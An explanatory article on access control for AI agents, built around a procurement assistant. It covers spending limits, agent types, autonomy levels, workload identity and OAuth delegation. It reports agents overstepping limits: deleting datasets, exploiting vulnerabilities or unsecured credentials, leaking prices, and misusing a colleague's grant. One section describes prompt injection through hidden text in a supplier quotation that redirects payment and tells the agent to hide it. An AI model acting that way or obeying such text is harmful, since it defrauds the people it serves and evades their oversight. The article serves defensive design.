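# Access control for AI agents by agent type, delegation and risk

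## What is access control, and why do AI agents strain it?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what with data, programs and machines. A hospital uses it to keep patients' records from the wrong staff, and a bank uses it to stop a junior clerk from releasing a large payment. For decades, requests came either from people or from programs that followed steps a programmer had written in advance. Organisations now also run AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out actions through tools to reach a goal. These tools may include email, a database, a web browser or a company's purchasing system. An agent's mistakes can therefore cost money or expose private data, so somebody has to decide which of its requests to allow.

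Every request has a subject (the person or program making it), a resource (the file, account or system it concerns) and an action (what the subject wants to do, such as read, delete or pay). A policy is a set of rules for which subjects may take which actions on which resources, and under what conditions. Programs often act on someone else's authority, so the field also needs the term principal, meaning any person, organisation, service or agent that can hold authority.

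Before a system can apply a policy, it has to know who is making the request. Authentication establishes the requester's identity with a password, a passkey or a cryptographic certificate. Authorization then decides what the requester may do. An employee with a valid login, for example, may still not be allowed to open the payroll file. The two are easy to confuse because a login screen seems to do both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, adds a third function, which is controlling where data goes after the requester has read it. A user might be allowed to open a document but not to send it to anyone.

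Least privilege is the principle that a subject should hold only the permissions its task needs. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every protected operation, even late in a session whose earlier operations were harmless.

Many systems divide access checks between two components. A policy enforcement point intercepts each request and sends its details to a policy decision point, which compares them with the policy and returns an answer. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the request. In a purchasing system, for example, the enforcement point would hold an order while the decision point looks up the buyer's limit. This division lets a company keep one set of rules for many applications instead of a slightly different copy in each.

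The location of the enforcement point matters a good deal with an agent. A developer can write "never spend more than 800 euros" into the model's instructions, but a language model is probabilistic, and other text that reaches it may override the instruction. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore argues that organisations should enforce limits through deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning. AWS sells such controls, but the argument doesn't depend on its products, because a purchasing system that compares an order's total with a limit gets the same result whatever the model has read.

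### One rule in two forms

The simplest policy is a list of named users beside each resource, and it becomes hard to manage as staff and files multiply. Role-based access control puts a job between the person and the permission. An administrator defines roles, attaches permissions to each role and assigns people to roles. Suppose a hospital wants nurse practitioners in its cardiology department to view the medical records of heart patients. In role-based form the rule takes two entries:

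```
Role "cardiology nurse practitioner" may VIEW folder "heart patients"
Nancy Smith has role "cardiology nurse practitioner"
```

Attribute-based access control tests facts about the request at the moment it arrives. The same rule becomes:

```
Permit VIEW if
    subject.job        = nurse practitioner
and subject.department = cardiology
and resource.content   = medical records of heart patients
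```

Nancy Smith and her rule come from Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues' *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2014), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-162. They define attribute-based access control as checking attributes of the subject, the object (their word for the resource), the operation and, in some cases, the environment against policy. An attribute can be any fact the system can look up, such as a job title, a file label or the time of day.

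When the hospital adds a second folder of heart patients' records, an administrator using role-based access control has to give the role access to the new folder. With attribute-based access control, the folder only needs the correct label. If Nancy Smith moves to oncology, updating her department entry blocks her access at the next request, without any change to the rule.

Hu and colleagues warn that large deployments of this flexible method can become complex, because they depend on infrastructure for managing attributes and on policies that a machine can enforce. They also assume that subjects already have trustworthy identities, and they state that they did not weigh the method's costs against those of the alternatives. Their guide is therefore a good authority on what attribute-based control is, but a weaker one on whether a given office should pay for it. The design also limits what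 a rule can test to the facts that somebody has recorded.

### The procurement assistant

A procurement assistant is an agent that compares suppliers' quotations and places orders in a company's purchasing system. In this example, it works for Dana, an employee who may spend up to 5,000 euros per order. Company policy caps any agent at 2,000 euros. Dana has asked the assistant to restock the print room and given it a budget of 800 euros. That budget is part of a grant, which is the authority an agent receives for a task, together with its limits and expiry.

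What the assistant may actually spend is its effective authority, the amount that remains after every applicable limit:

min(5,000; 2,000; 800) = 800 euros

If Dana raised the grant to 3,000 euros, the company's cap would still limit the assistant to 2,000. If a colleague with a personal limit of 500 euros made the same 800-euro grant, the assistant's limit would be 500, because people can't delegate authority they don't have.

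With role-based access control, an assistant that takes Dana's role can place an order of 5,000 euros, more than six times the 800 she intended. A separate role for purchasing agents would lower the limit to 2,000 euros, two and a half times the grant. An administrator could create a role for this one task, with a limit of 800 euros, and delete it on Friday. But a company where 200 employees each write two grants a day would then need 400 new roles daily, each functioning as an attribute.

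An attribute-based rule can carry the three limits directly:

```
Permit PLACE ORDER if
    subject.type = procurement assistant
and grant.holder = subject
and grant.giver  = order.requester
and order.total  <= requester.order_limit          (5,000)
and order.total  <= company.agent_cap              (2,000)
and order.total + grant.spent <= grant.limit       (800)
and current_time <  grant.expiry
```

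The entry for money already spent is easy to forget. Without it, the assistant could place ten orders of 790 euros, and every one would pass.

### Steps that nobody wrote down

Conventional business software follows a path that a developer laid out, so an administrator can list the permissions the path needs. Dana instead gives the assistant a goal, which it might pursue by ordering from the usual supplier, searching the web for a cheaper one, or uploading last year's invoices to an outside comparison service. Any of these could get toner to the print room, but the upload also discloses the company's prices to a third party. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that permission for one path to a goal does not necessarily cover another, and that reaching the goal does not prove the agent stayed within its authority.

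This makes least privilege hard to apply in advance. If the administrator permits only the obvious steps, the assistant stalls when the usual supplier has no stock, but permitting everything that might prove useful gives it far more authority than most runs require. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes broad role-based entitlements as an old problem that agents are set to worsen. An agent with wide access may use unexpected tools and delete a dataset or a codebase. The post adds that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find unsecured credentials, which could give it access that its policy was meant to deny.

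Timing also causes problems. Zhou and Zhang point to queued operations that outlast their approval and to retries of operations whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the assistant sends an order for 450 euros, receives no acknowledgement and sends it again. Each order is within the grant, but together they total 900 euros. The running total in the rule above would stop the duplicate if the purchasing system counts each order on receipt, without waiting for the missing acknowledgement.

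### Text that gives orders

The assistant has to read material from outside the company, such as the supplier's quotation. This matters for security because a language model, unlike ordinary programs, does not keep its instructions apart from the data it processes. It takes in Dana's request, the company's rules and the quotation as text in one context, and bases its next step on all of them.

Prompt injection exploits this by using text the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. The attacker can type the text to the agent (direct injection) or plant it where the agent will come across it (indirect injection). For example, an attacker could add small white text at the foot of a price quotation, telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks, that it should use a new account, and that it should not mention this to the buyer.

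If the assistant complies, it becomes what Norm Hardy in 1988 called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user with no right to change those records told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission.

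The assistant's case has the same structure. The purchasing system authenticates the assistant correctly, finds Dana's grant and permits the order of 790 euros. Nothing in the identity or the amount shows that the request came from a stranger. Spending limits cap the loss but don't prevent the trick. The stranger gets at most 800 euros, whereas Dana's own role would have allowed 5,000 an order.

To block the trick, the policy has to consider where the bank account number came from. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that may authorise one. A quotation can provide a price, but it cannot authorise a higher limit or a new payee, even once it is in the agent's context. ToolFence, one of the systems they survey, partly applies this distinction by checking the origin of sensitive values in a tool call, as well as whether the call stays within a budget.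 A similar rule for the assistant would accept account numbers only from the company's own register of suppliers, so its protection would depend on how well the company guards the register.

Fraud of this kind can also look legitimate in the audit logs. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, describes such scenarios from security guidance, in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or alter contracts.

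### An agent with several masters

A role attached to an agent records what the agent may do, but not whom it is currently serving, which can change partway through a task. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals within a single task.

Suppose Dana's colleague Milan asks the assistant to add a desk lamp and a keyboard to the print-room delivery, and gives it a grant of 300 euros. The assistant prepares one order for 1,050 euros, which is more than either grant but less than their total of 1,100. The order is proper if Dana's supplies cost 770 euros and Milan's cost 280, but improper if Dana's cost 900 and the assistant has used Milan's grant to cover the excess. The purchasing system can distinguish these cases only if each line of the order names the person who requested the item.

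Reading data raises a similar problem. An assistant that may read both employees' budgets could give Milan a summary containing figures that only Dana may see. A permission that belongs to the agent alone is clearly not enough. How an agent should hold and prove authority from other people is the subject of delegation, a large topic of its own.

### What NIST has proposed

NIST took up these problems in February 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes the designs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The project would cover ways to tell agents from humans, authorise them, link them to the users who delegate to them, log what they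 do and track the origin of the prompts and data that reach them. The document is a non-binding draft concept paper, open for comment until 2 April 2026.

Its authors were considering six standards or groups of standards. The right-hand column applies each to Dana's case.

| Standard | Function | Possible use for the procurement assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Gives agents a uniform way to find and use tools, data and services | Connects the assistant to the purchasing system |
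| OAuth 2.0/2.1 and extensions | Conveys authorization to a service in tokens | Carries the limits of Dana's grant |
| OpenID Connect | Adds authentication to OAuth | Confirms that it was Dana who signed in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Issue cryptographic identities to running software | Prove that the caller is the assistant |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Withdraws the assistant's identity when the company retires it |
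| Next Generation Access Control | Evaluates attribute-based policies over a graph of users, objects and attributes | Applies the three spending limits |

The planned sources also included NIST's guidance on digital identity, protecting tokens and zero trust, an approach in which a system does not grant access just because a request comes from inside the network.

In the paper, Booth and colleagues mostly pose questions about authorization. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and whether policies can change while it runs, for example when it gains a new tool. They also ask how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action or convey what it intends. Delegation and the link between an agent's identity and the human who approves its actions are open questions too. Milan's summary is an example of another, which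 is how sensitive the result is when an agent combines data from several sources, and whether the user may see it.

The project's scope is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concentrates on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control and visibility, and will not initially address external agents from untrusted sources. This is a real gap for procurement, because a supplier may have its own sales agent, and the assistant would then be negotiating with the kind of agent that the project excludes from its initial work.

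The paper drew over 600 formal replies, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November. Besides the August blog post, NIST has since finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, in September (NIST, 2026), and published ten design principles, on 27 October. The principles appear in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post Booth wrote with three co-authors.

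According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should be involved as the stakes rise. The principles also call for a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions and separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which amounts to an argument for enforcing limits outside the agent. NIST says no single measure is enough to prevent the confused deputy problem, so the defence combines delegation, least privilege, separation of policy and deterministic access decisions.

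Unlike the February paper, the tenets cover consumer uses as well as enterprise ones. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans to address this with a practice guide that includes working examples, but as of mid-November 2026 even a draft project description had yet to appear. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE project's web page, offered a summary of the comments and invited more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) For now, NIST provides principles and component standards, and organisations must work out how to combine them.

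Biometric Update also reports advice that organisations should apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its operating environment, and the data, tools and skills it can reach. A policy can do this by checking the type of agent making each request, the delegation that gives the agent its authority, and the risk of the requested action. It can also check context, meaning facts beyond identity and standing permissions, such as the current task, the time, the source of the data and the agent's earlier actions. For example, the procurement assistant might order toner for 300 euros and, a minute later, ask to change a supplier's bank details. A policy that checked only the agent's type and who granted its authority would treat the two requests alike.

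## What kinds of agent should a policy distinguish?

A company with hundreds of agents can't write a separate rule for each, so its policy needs categories. An agent type is a category that the policy assigns to an agent based on its function, reach and autonomy. For example, a company might let purchasing agents place orders but give research assistants no access to the purchasing system.

Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, finds no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI stresses that a system completes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A buyer can therefore infer very little from the label "agent" about what permissions a product should have.

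### Sorting by function

Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) distinguishes agents by their function and task domain, by their autonomy and degree of human oversight, by the environment they work in, and by their authority to act and the systems they can reach. It derives seven types of agent from these four axes.

| Agent type | What it does | Example |
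|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | Pursues goals with minimal human intervention | Deep research agent |
| Coding assistant | Writes code and helps to build software | Claude Code, Codex |
| Decision support system | Supplies information for a person's decision | Tool that advises physicians |
| Embedded or physical agent | Operates a vehicle, robot or industrial machine | Waymo's self-driving cars |
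| Knowledge assistant | Finds and summarises information | Question-answering agent |
| Tool-using agent | Calls outside tools and services | Agent that queries databases through MCP |
| Transaction or commerce agent | Carries out financial or commercial actions | Algorithmic trading agent |

Dana's procurement assistant is a transaction agent because it buys things. It is also a tool-using agent because it reaches the purchasing system through MCP, and it might count as an autonomous agent if Dana lets it run unsupervised for long enough. The types overlap because "coding assistant" describes a job, "tool-using" a way of working, and "autonomous" a degree of independence.

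Liu and colleagues score a typical agent of each type and rate the transaction agent as medium risk and the tool-using agent as high risk. An employee registering the procurement assistant could therefore get lighter controls by labelling it a transaction agent. The transaction agent's profile is also hard to reconcile with the scoring rubric. It scores 1 out of 3 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory systems, although the rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions.

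Liu and colleagues describe these profiles as illustrative and tell users to assess the specific system instead of inferring its risk from its type. In one of their examples, a knowledge assistant is usually medium risk but becomes high risk if it remembers users across sessions and works with regulated data.

Another approach is to record several properties of each agent and dispense with the single label. Kim, Liu and colleagues do this in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security. They rate agents on seven dimensions:

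- how far the agent relies on outside data
- how sensitive the data it can reach is
- who determines its sequence of steps
- which actions it can take
- what it remembers
- which tools it can call
- how users interact with it

The procurement assistant would rate as highly flexible on outside data, since it reads quotations from any supplier, and on actions, since it can place orders. An administrator learns more from these ratings than from the word "transaction". But even with only three levels on each of the seven dimensions, there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible combinations, far too many for a company to write a rule for each. Types are less precise, but people can maintain a policy based on them.

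### Sorting by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. The right-hand column applies the levels to Dana's purchase.

| Level | User's role | How the procurement assistant would work |
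|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Dana plans the purchase and calls on the assistant for single steps |
| L2 | Collaborator | Dana and the assistant share the planning and the work, and she can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The assistant leads, but asks Dana which products and suppliers she prefers |
| L4 | Approver | The assistant buys on its own and contacts Dana only when it is stuck or needs her consent to a consequential step |
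| L5 | Observer | The assistant makes every decision, and Dana can only read its logs or switch it off |

Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability. A very capable agent can work at L1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which grows with the agent's tools. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. The procurement assistant could therefore work at any of the five levels with the same model and tools. As described so far, it belongs at L4, though Liu and colleagues, who adopt these levels, put most transaction agents at L3.

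An L4 label in an access policy doesn't guarantee that a human approves anything, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. The level names can also be confused with those in *Levels of AGI*, an earlier scale that Lassiter and Bent also cover. That scale puts "consultant" below "collaborator", the reverse of Feng's order, because its labels describe the AI's role instead of the user's.

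### Sorting by permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that a team at ExxonMobil developed to decide how much autonomy its own agents should have. The scheme gives each agent a capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it can technically do, and an Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, for what the organisation authorises it to do.

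| Allowed level | Human's part | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carries out the work and calls the agent when needed | Perform a single bounded task |
| A2, "instructions on" | Makes the decisions and takes all the actions | Give advice |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out multi-step work, if a person approves the actions, can reverse them or has a way to limit the damage |
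| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits in advance | Act within those limits without approval of individual steps |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Make and carry out operating decisions under that policy |

Reviewers begin with capability, which determines the highest level they may consider. A C3 agent, for example, can go no higher than A3. They then weigh the possible harm, whether people can undo the agent's actions, and who would answer for a failure. If the risk is unacceptable, they consider a lower level. An agent that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

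Companies already separate what employees can do from what they are allowed to do. Dana might be able to negotiate a 50,000-euro contract but be authorized to spend only 5,000 euros per order. If an AI assistant's permissions depended on its capability, a supplier's model upgrade could expand them without anyone in the company agreeing to it. Rating capability and permission separately also lets the company raise or lower an agent's permissions without retesting its abilities.

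Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems that each run one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It rates C4 because it can break a goal into steps and coordinate several smaller agents, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It rates C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can correct an equipment sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

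These cases show that a large company can apply the framework to real systems. They don't demonstrate that it manages risk effectively, as the paper claims, because the paper doesn't report how often either system failed or compare the results with those of another arrangement.

The procurement assistant probably rates C4, since it can turn "restock the print room" into its own plan. If Dana sets the 800-euro budget and doesn't review individual orders, the assistant works at A4. It could work at A3 if she approved each order, or if she supervised it and could cancel its orders. Supervision might be enough for toner from a supplier that accepts cancellations, but letterhead printed with the company's name would need her approval first.

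The numbers in the two autonomy scales don't match. Suppose the assistant buys toner on its own but needs Dana's consent for anything she can't cancel. This assistant is L4 on Feng's scale, because Dana is an approver, but A3 on the ExxonMobil scale, because A4 involves no approval of individual actions. A company that read "level 4" in the developer's documentation and entered A4 in its own policy would accidentally remove the approval step.

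The organisation's permission is more useful for access control than the developer's design, because the purchasing system can enforce the permission whatever level of autonomy the developer intended.

### Whose identity does the system see?

A rule about transaction agents works only if the purchasing system can identify the caller as a transaction agent. Kim and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a system can assign identity. User-level identity ties every action to a person, so the purchasing system would identify only Dana. Agent-level identity gives the procurement assistant its own identity. Task-level identity is a short-lived identity for one job, such as this week's print-room order.

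A type rule needs at least agent-level identity. If the assistant logs in as Dana, the purchasing system can't apply the company's 2,000-euro cap on agents, because the login doesn't show that an agent is involved. Task-level identity suits Dana's 800-euro grant better, since it can expire with the task. Kim and colleagues note that whether to attribute an action to the person, the agent or the task is still an open question, and that the answer often differs between fields.

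Many companies can't yet apply such rules. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung's *AI Identity* (2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret codes that let software use a service. If a knowledge assistant and a purchasing agent share a key, the service can't tell them apart.

Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish an agent's identity from the identities of its model and its workload. The model is the trained system, which many agents may share. The agent is a particular configuration of that model, including its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer) and the tools it may call. A workload is one running copy of the software, and a single configuration may run as thousands of workloads. Agent type is a property of the configuration, since the procurement assistant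 and a chatbot that suggests recipes could use the same model.

### From a running program to a credential

Workload identity lets a program prove what it is without a stored password. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is a set of standards for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements them. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the process, which for the procurement assistant would run as follows:

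1. An administrator registers the assistant on a central SPIRE server. The entry pairs an identity, such as `spiffe://company.example/procurement-assistant`, with properties that the running program must have, such as a particular user account on the machine.
2. A small SPIRE program starts on the machine where the assistant will run, and proves to the server which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it can present an identity document that the platform supplies to that machine. A physical server could use a private key held in a security chip.
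3. The server checks the proof, with Amazon in this case. It then gives the SPIRE program a credential of its own, along with the registration entries for that machine.
4. The SPIRE program obtains signed credentials for those entries and stores them.
5. The assistant starts and requests its identity through a local interface.
6. The SPIRE program asks the operating system which process made the request, and looks up facts about it, such as its user account and file path.
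7. If these facts match the registration entry, the SPIRE program gives the assistant its credential, known as an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document).

SPIFFE's documentation calls the program on each machine an "agent", but the program is unrelated to AI. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains that the process checks both the machine and how the workload came to run on it. A thief who copied the assistant's code to a laptop would therefore fail at step 2.

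The assistant can then present its SVID when it connects to the purchasing system. The credential is short-lived, and SPIRE renews it automatically. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), by two authors from Aurite AI, describes their own system, whose workload credentials last only minutes, so the operator can revoke one by not reissuing it. The paper also warns against letting the purchasing system read the caller's name from a field in the message, because the agent could then choose its own identity. The policy should use the identity that the connection has proved.

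This method lets a company vouch only for what runs on machines it controls. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that agents often work with outside organisations that can't see those machines. SPIRE could identify Dana's assistant inside her company, but it couldn't by itself identify a supplier's sales agent.

### What can a company verify?

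The credential gives only the assistant's name, so the policy decision point has to use that name to look up the assistant's type in the company's register of agents. Some entries in the register are more reliable than others.

The company can verify the host through the machine check in step 2, and the code version by comparing the software's digest, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with that of the approved release. No program can measure who owns an agent, but the company can check the owner against staff records when it registers the agent. Automatic registration can easily omit this check. South describes one such method, used with MCP, that lets any program obtain credentials without a link to an accountable person or organisation.

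Purpose and autonomy are different because they are only someone's claims. The register may describe the program as a procurement assistant that works at L4, but SPIRE can't confirm either claim. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". South recommends adding the model, its version and its capabilities to an agent's identity. That would give a policy more information to use, but a capability listed in a signed credential is still only a claim unless the issuer has tested it.

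*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) goes further towards checking the configuration itself. Just before an agent runs, the ATI system compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. The hash is another fingerprint, which changes if even one character of the prompt changes. The system has so far only been simulated, and the simulation doesn't check the host or the software container. Approving the prompt also doesn't prevent prompt injection through a supplier's quotation.

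Feng and colleagues propose a test for declared autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it progressively more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. An agent may need help because its developer designed it to wait for approval or because it is bad at the tasks, and the test could put both kinds of agent at the same level. The test may therefore be an unreliable measure of how much restraint the developer has built in.

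A company can often replace the declaration with a control outside the agent, as it does with spending limits. For example, it can limit a question-answering agent to read-only tools, even though it can't prove that answering questions is the agent's purpose.

### When an agent changes type

The strongest objection to type-based rules is that a general-purpose agent has no fixed type. Suppose a company deploys a knowledge assistant that reads quotations and answers questions about them. If somebody connects it to the purchasing system, it becomes a transaction agent. If it then gains a tool for running code and a new system prompt, it resembles a coding assistant. The model is the same throughout, and the name on its credential may be too.

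*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) supports this objection. It argues that what an agent can do depends on its available tools as well as its model, and that an agent may acquire capabilities while it runs. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents, instead treats both tools and model as relatively stable attributes that an issuer can certify in advance. It checks only changing conditions, such as context and workload, at the time of an interaction. Which view fits depends on the deployment. If an administrator approves every tool, the list may stay the same for months, but if an agent finds tools for itself, its certificate could be out of date within hours.

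An agent's type is more useful as an upper limit that can rule out whole classes of action, while the grant and the details of the request narrow what remains. If a policy abandoned types and judged each request on its own facts, a gap in the rules for individual requests could expose every system the agent can reach.

Suppose the company's spending ceiling is 2,000 euros for transaction agents and zero for knowledge assistants. Dana gives the newly connected agent her usual grant of 800 euros, but nobody has updated its type. Its effective authority is:

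min(5,000; 2,000; 800; 0) = 0 euros

The agent can't buy anything until somebody reviews it. If the reviewer reclassifies it as a transaction agent, the last figure becomes 2,000 and the result rises to 800. The new type removes a barrier, but the authority to spend still comes from Dana's grant. Wrongly labeling a knowledge assistant as a transaction agent also does limited damage, because the assistant still can't spend money without a grant.

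Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that work similarly. An independent body would certify the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A new tool that can alter a database, for example, could invalidate the certificate, although a minor change might need only a quick review. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes changes to the underlying model as a reason to reassess, and calls on model developers to signal material changes, such as fine-tuning.

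This protection depends on somebody noticing the change. A company could record the approved model, prompt and tools beside each agent's type, and suspend the type when any of them changes. If it did this for every corrected typo, staff would soon look for a way around the check, so it makes sense to reserve a full review for changes that add a tool, widen access or replace the model. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a control system must know what an agent consists of and whether that has changed, but this is the only part of their design they haven't yet connected to the system that authorises requests. Without that connection, an agent can gain a new tool and keep its old type until the next manual review.

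## On whose authority is the agent acting?

An agent's type limits what it may ever do, but Dana's procurement assistant can't spend anything until someone gives it authority. A delegation model is how an agent holds that authority. The assistant might use Dana's identity, act on her behalf under its own name, act in its own right, or receive authority from another agent. The model determines what the purchasing system can check and whom the company can ask to explain an order that goes wrong.

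| Delegation model | Identity the service receives | Permissions that apply | Who answers inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana's only | Dana's, or the part of them that the credential carries | Dana on paper, even if she knew nothing of the order |
| On behalf of a user | Dana's and the assistant's | Only what Dana's rights, her grant and the limits on the assistant all allow | Dana for the task she set, and the assistant's owner for how it works |
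| In its own right | The assistant's only | Those an administrator gave the assistant | The assistant's registered owner |
| From another agent | The sub-agent's, ideally with every link back to Dana | Only what every link in the chain allows | Dana and the owner of each agent, in shares the company has to settle |

*RFC 8693*, an OAuth standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one token for another, defines impersonation as being indistinguishable from another party within some set of rights. That set can be small, and the credential can expire or work only once. For example, Dana could let the assistant use her identity for a single order of up to 800 euros. The company's records would still show Dana placing the order, whether she chose the goods or the assistant followed an instruction hidden in a quotation.

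Some agents impersonate people without any special token. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation describes agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing as a person would. If Dana has a session open, the purchasing website treats the assistant's clicks as hers, and the assistant bypasses controls designed for software interfaces. The white paper recommends replacing impersonation with explicit delegation, but for browser agents it cites only early work such as Web Bot Auth, a proposal that lets an agent's platform sign the agent's web requests. The signature identifies the platform but doesn't prove that Dana granted the agent any authority.

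Letting an agent act in its own right suits work that nobody requests, such as a monthly toner order charged to the print room's budget. According to the white paper, some agents will alternate between independent work and work for a user. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, instead require every agent to act under a user's delegation. A company could meet that requirement by having its facilities manager delegate the monthly order. Each purchase would then be made on a named person's authority, but the orders would stop when she left unless somebody replaced her delegation.

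### One token, two identities

OAuth lets a person authorise one service to use another without handing over a password. For example, a traveller can let a calendar service read her itinerary from an airline. Once she consents, an authorization server issues a token that the calendar service presents to the airline. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this design assumes that a person is present to consent and that one client connects directly to one service. Companies that apply the design unchanged to agents tend to let the agent reuse the person's token or give the agent an API key with broad access.

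The exchange in RFC 8693 offers a way to name both parties. Dana's order could run as follows:

1. Dana signs in, and the authorization server issues a token that identifies her (the subject token). It can include a `may_act` entry, which names the assistant as a program that may act for her.
2. The assistant uses its workload credential to obtain a token that identifies itself (the actor token).
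3. The assistant sends both tokens to the authorization server and requests a new one for the purchasing system.
4. The server validates both tokens, checks the `may_act` entry and applies the company's policy.
5. The server issues a token that names Dana and the assistant.
6. The assistant sends this token to the purchasing system with the order.

The decoded token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":      "https://login.company.example",
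  "aud":      "https://purchasing.company.example",
  "exp":      1794388200,
  "sub":      "dana@company.example",
  "act":      { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/procurement-assistant" },
  "scope":    "place_order",
  "grant_id": "print-room-17"
}
```

The `iss` entry gives the issuer, `aud` the service that should accept the token, and `exp` the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 09:10 UTC on 11 November 2026). The `sub` entry gives the subject, Dana, because the order uses her authority, and `act` identifies the assistant as the acting party. A digital signature, which the sample omits, stops the assistant from editing these entries.

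If the assistant sent only Dana's token in step 3, the server could issue only an impersonation token, which has no `act` entry. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee an `act` entry, because the standard doesn't require the server to name both parties. A company that wants delegation has to configure its server to require it.

The `grant_id` entry is specific to this example and isn't part of RFC 8693. Without it, the purchasing system would know from `place_order` that the assistant may order, but not how much it may spend. Zhou and Zhang describe the same loss of detail with email. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that allows it to send any email. The mail service can validate that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. With the `grant_id`, the purchasing system can look up Dana's 800-euro limit and how much the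 assistant has already spent.

### Four limits on one order

Once the purchasing system knows who is involved, it can calculate the assistant's effective authority:

effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ grant ∩ company policy

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action is allowed only if all four permit it. The limit on an order's value is the smallest figure, which is still Dana's grant of 800 euros.

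The formula also applies to limits that aren't numbers. Suppose Dana's grant names two suppliers, Alder and Birch, while company policy lets agents buy only from Birch and Cedar.

| Source of the limit | Highest order in euros | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's rights | 5,000 | Any |
| The assistant's ceiling | 2,000 | Any |
| Dana's grant | 800 | Alder, Birch |
| Company policy | 2,000 | Birch, Cedar |
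| **Effective authority** | **800** | **Birch** |

If Birch runs out of toner, the assistant can't buy any, even with the whole 800 euros unspent. Raising the budget wouldn't help, but adding Cedar to the grant would.

A refusal is therefore more useful if it includes the limit that the request exceeded. An order for 1,500 euros exceeds only the grant, which Dana can increase. An order for 2,500 euros also exceeds the cap on agents, so she would have to place it herself.

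The purchasing system should repeat the calculation for every order, because any of the limits may have changed since the last order. If Dana's manager cuts her personal limit to 500 euros on Wednesday, a token issued on Tuesday with a limit of 800 euros would be out of date.

### Proving the grant to a supplier

Inside the company, the assistant and the purchasing system trust the same authorization server. An outside supplier has no such relationship with the assistant. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OpenID Connect so that the assistant could present three tokens:

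- a user ID token, which identifies Dana in the same way as an ordinary login
- an agent ID token, which identifies the assistant and may describe its capabilities and limitations
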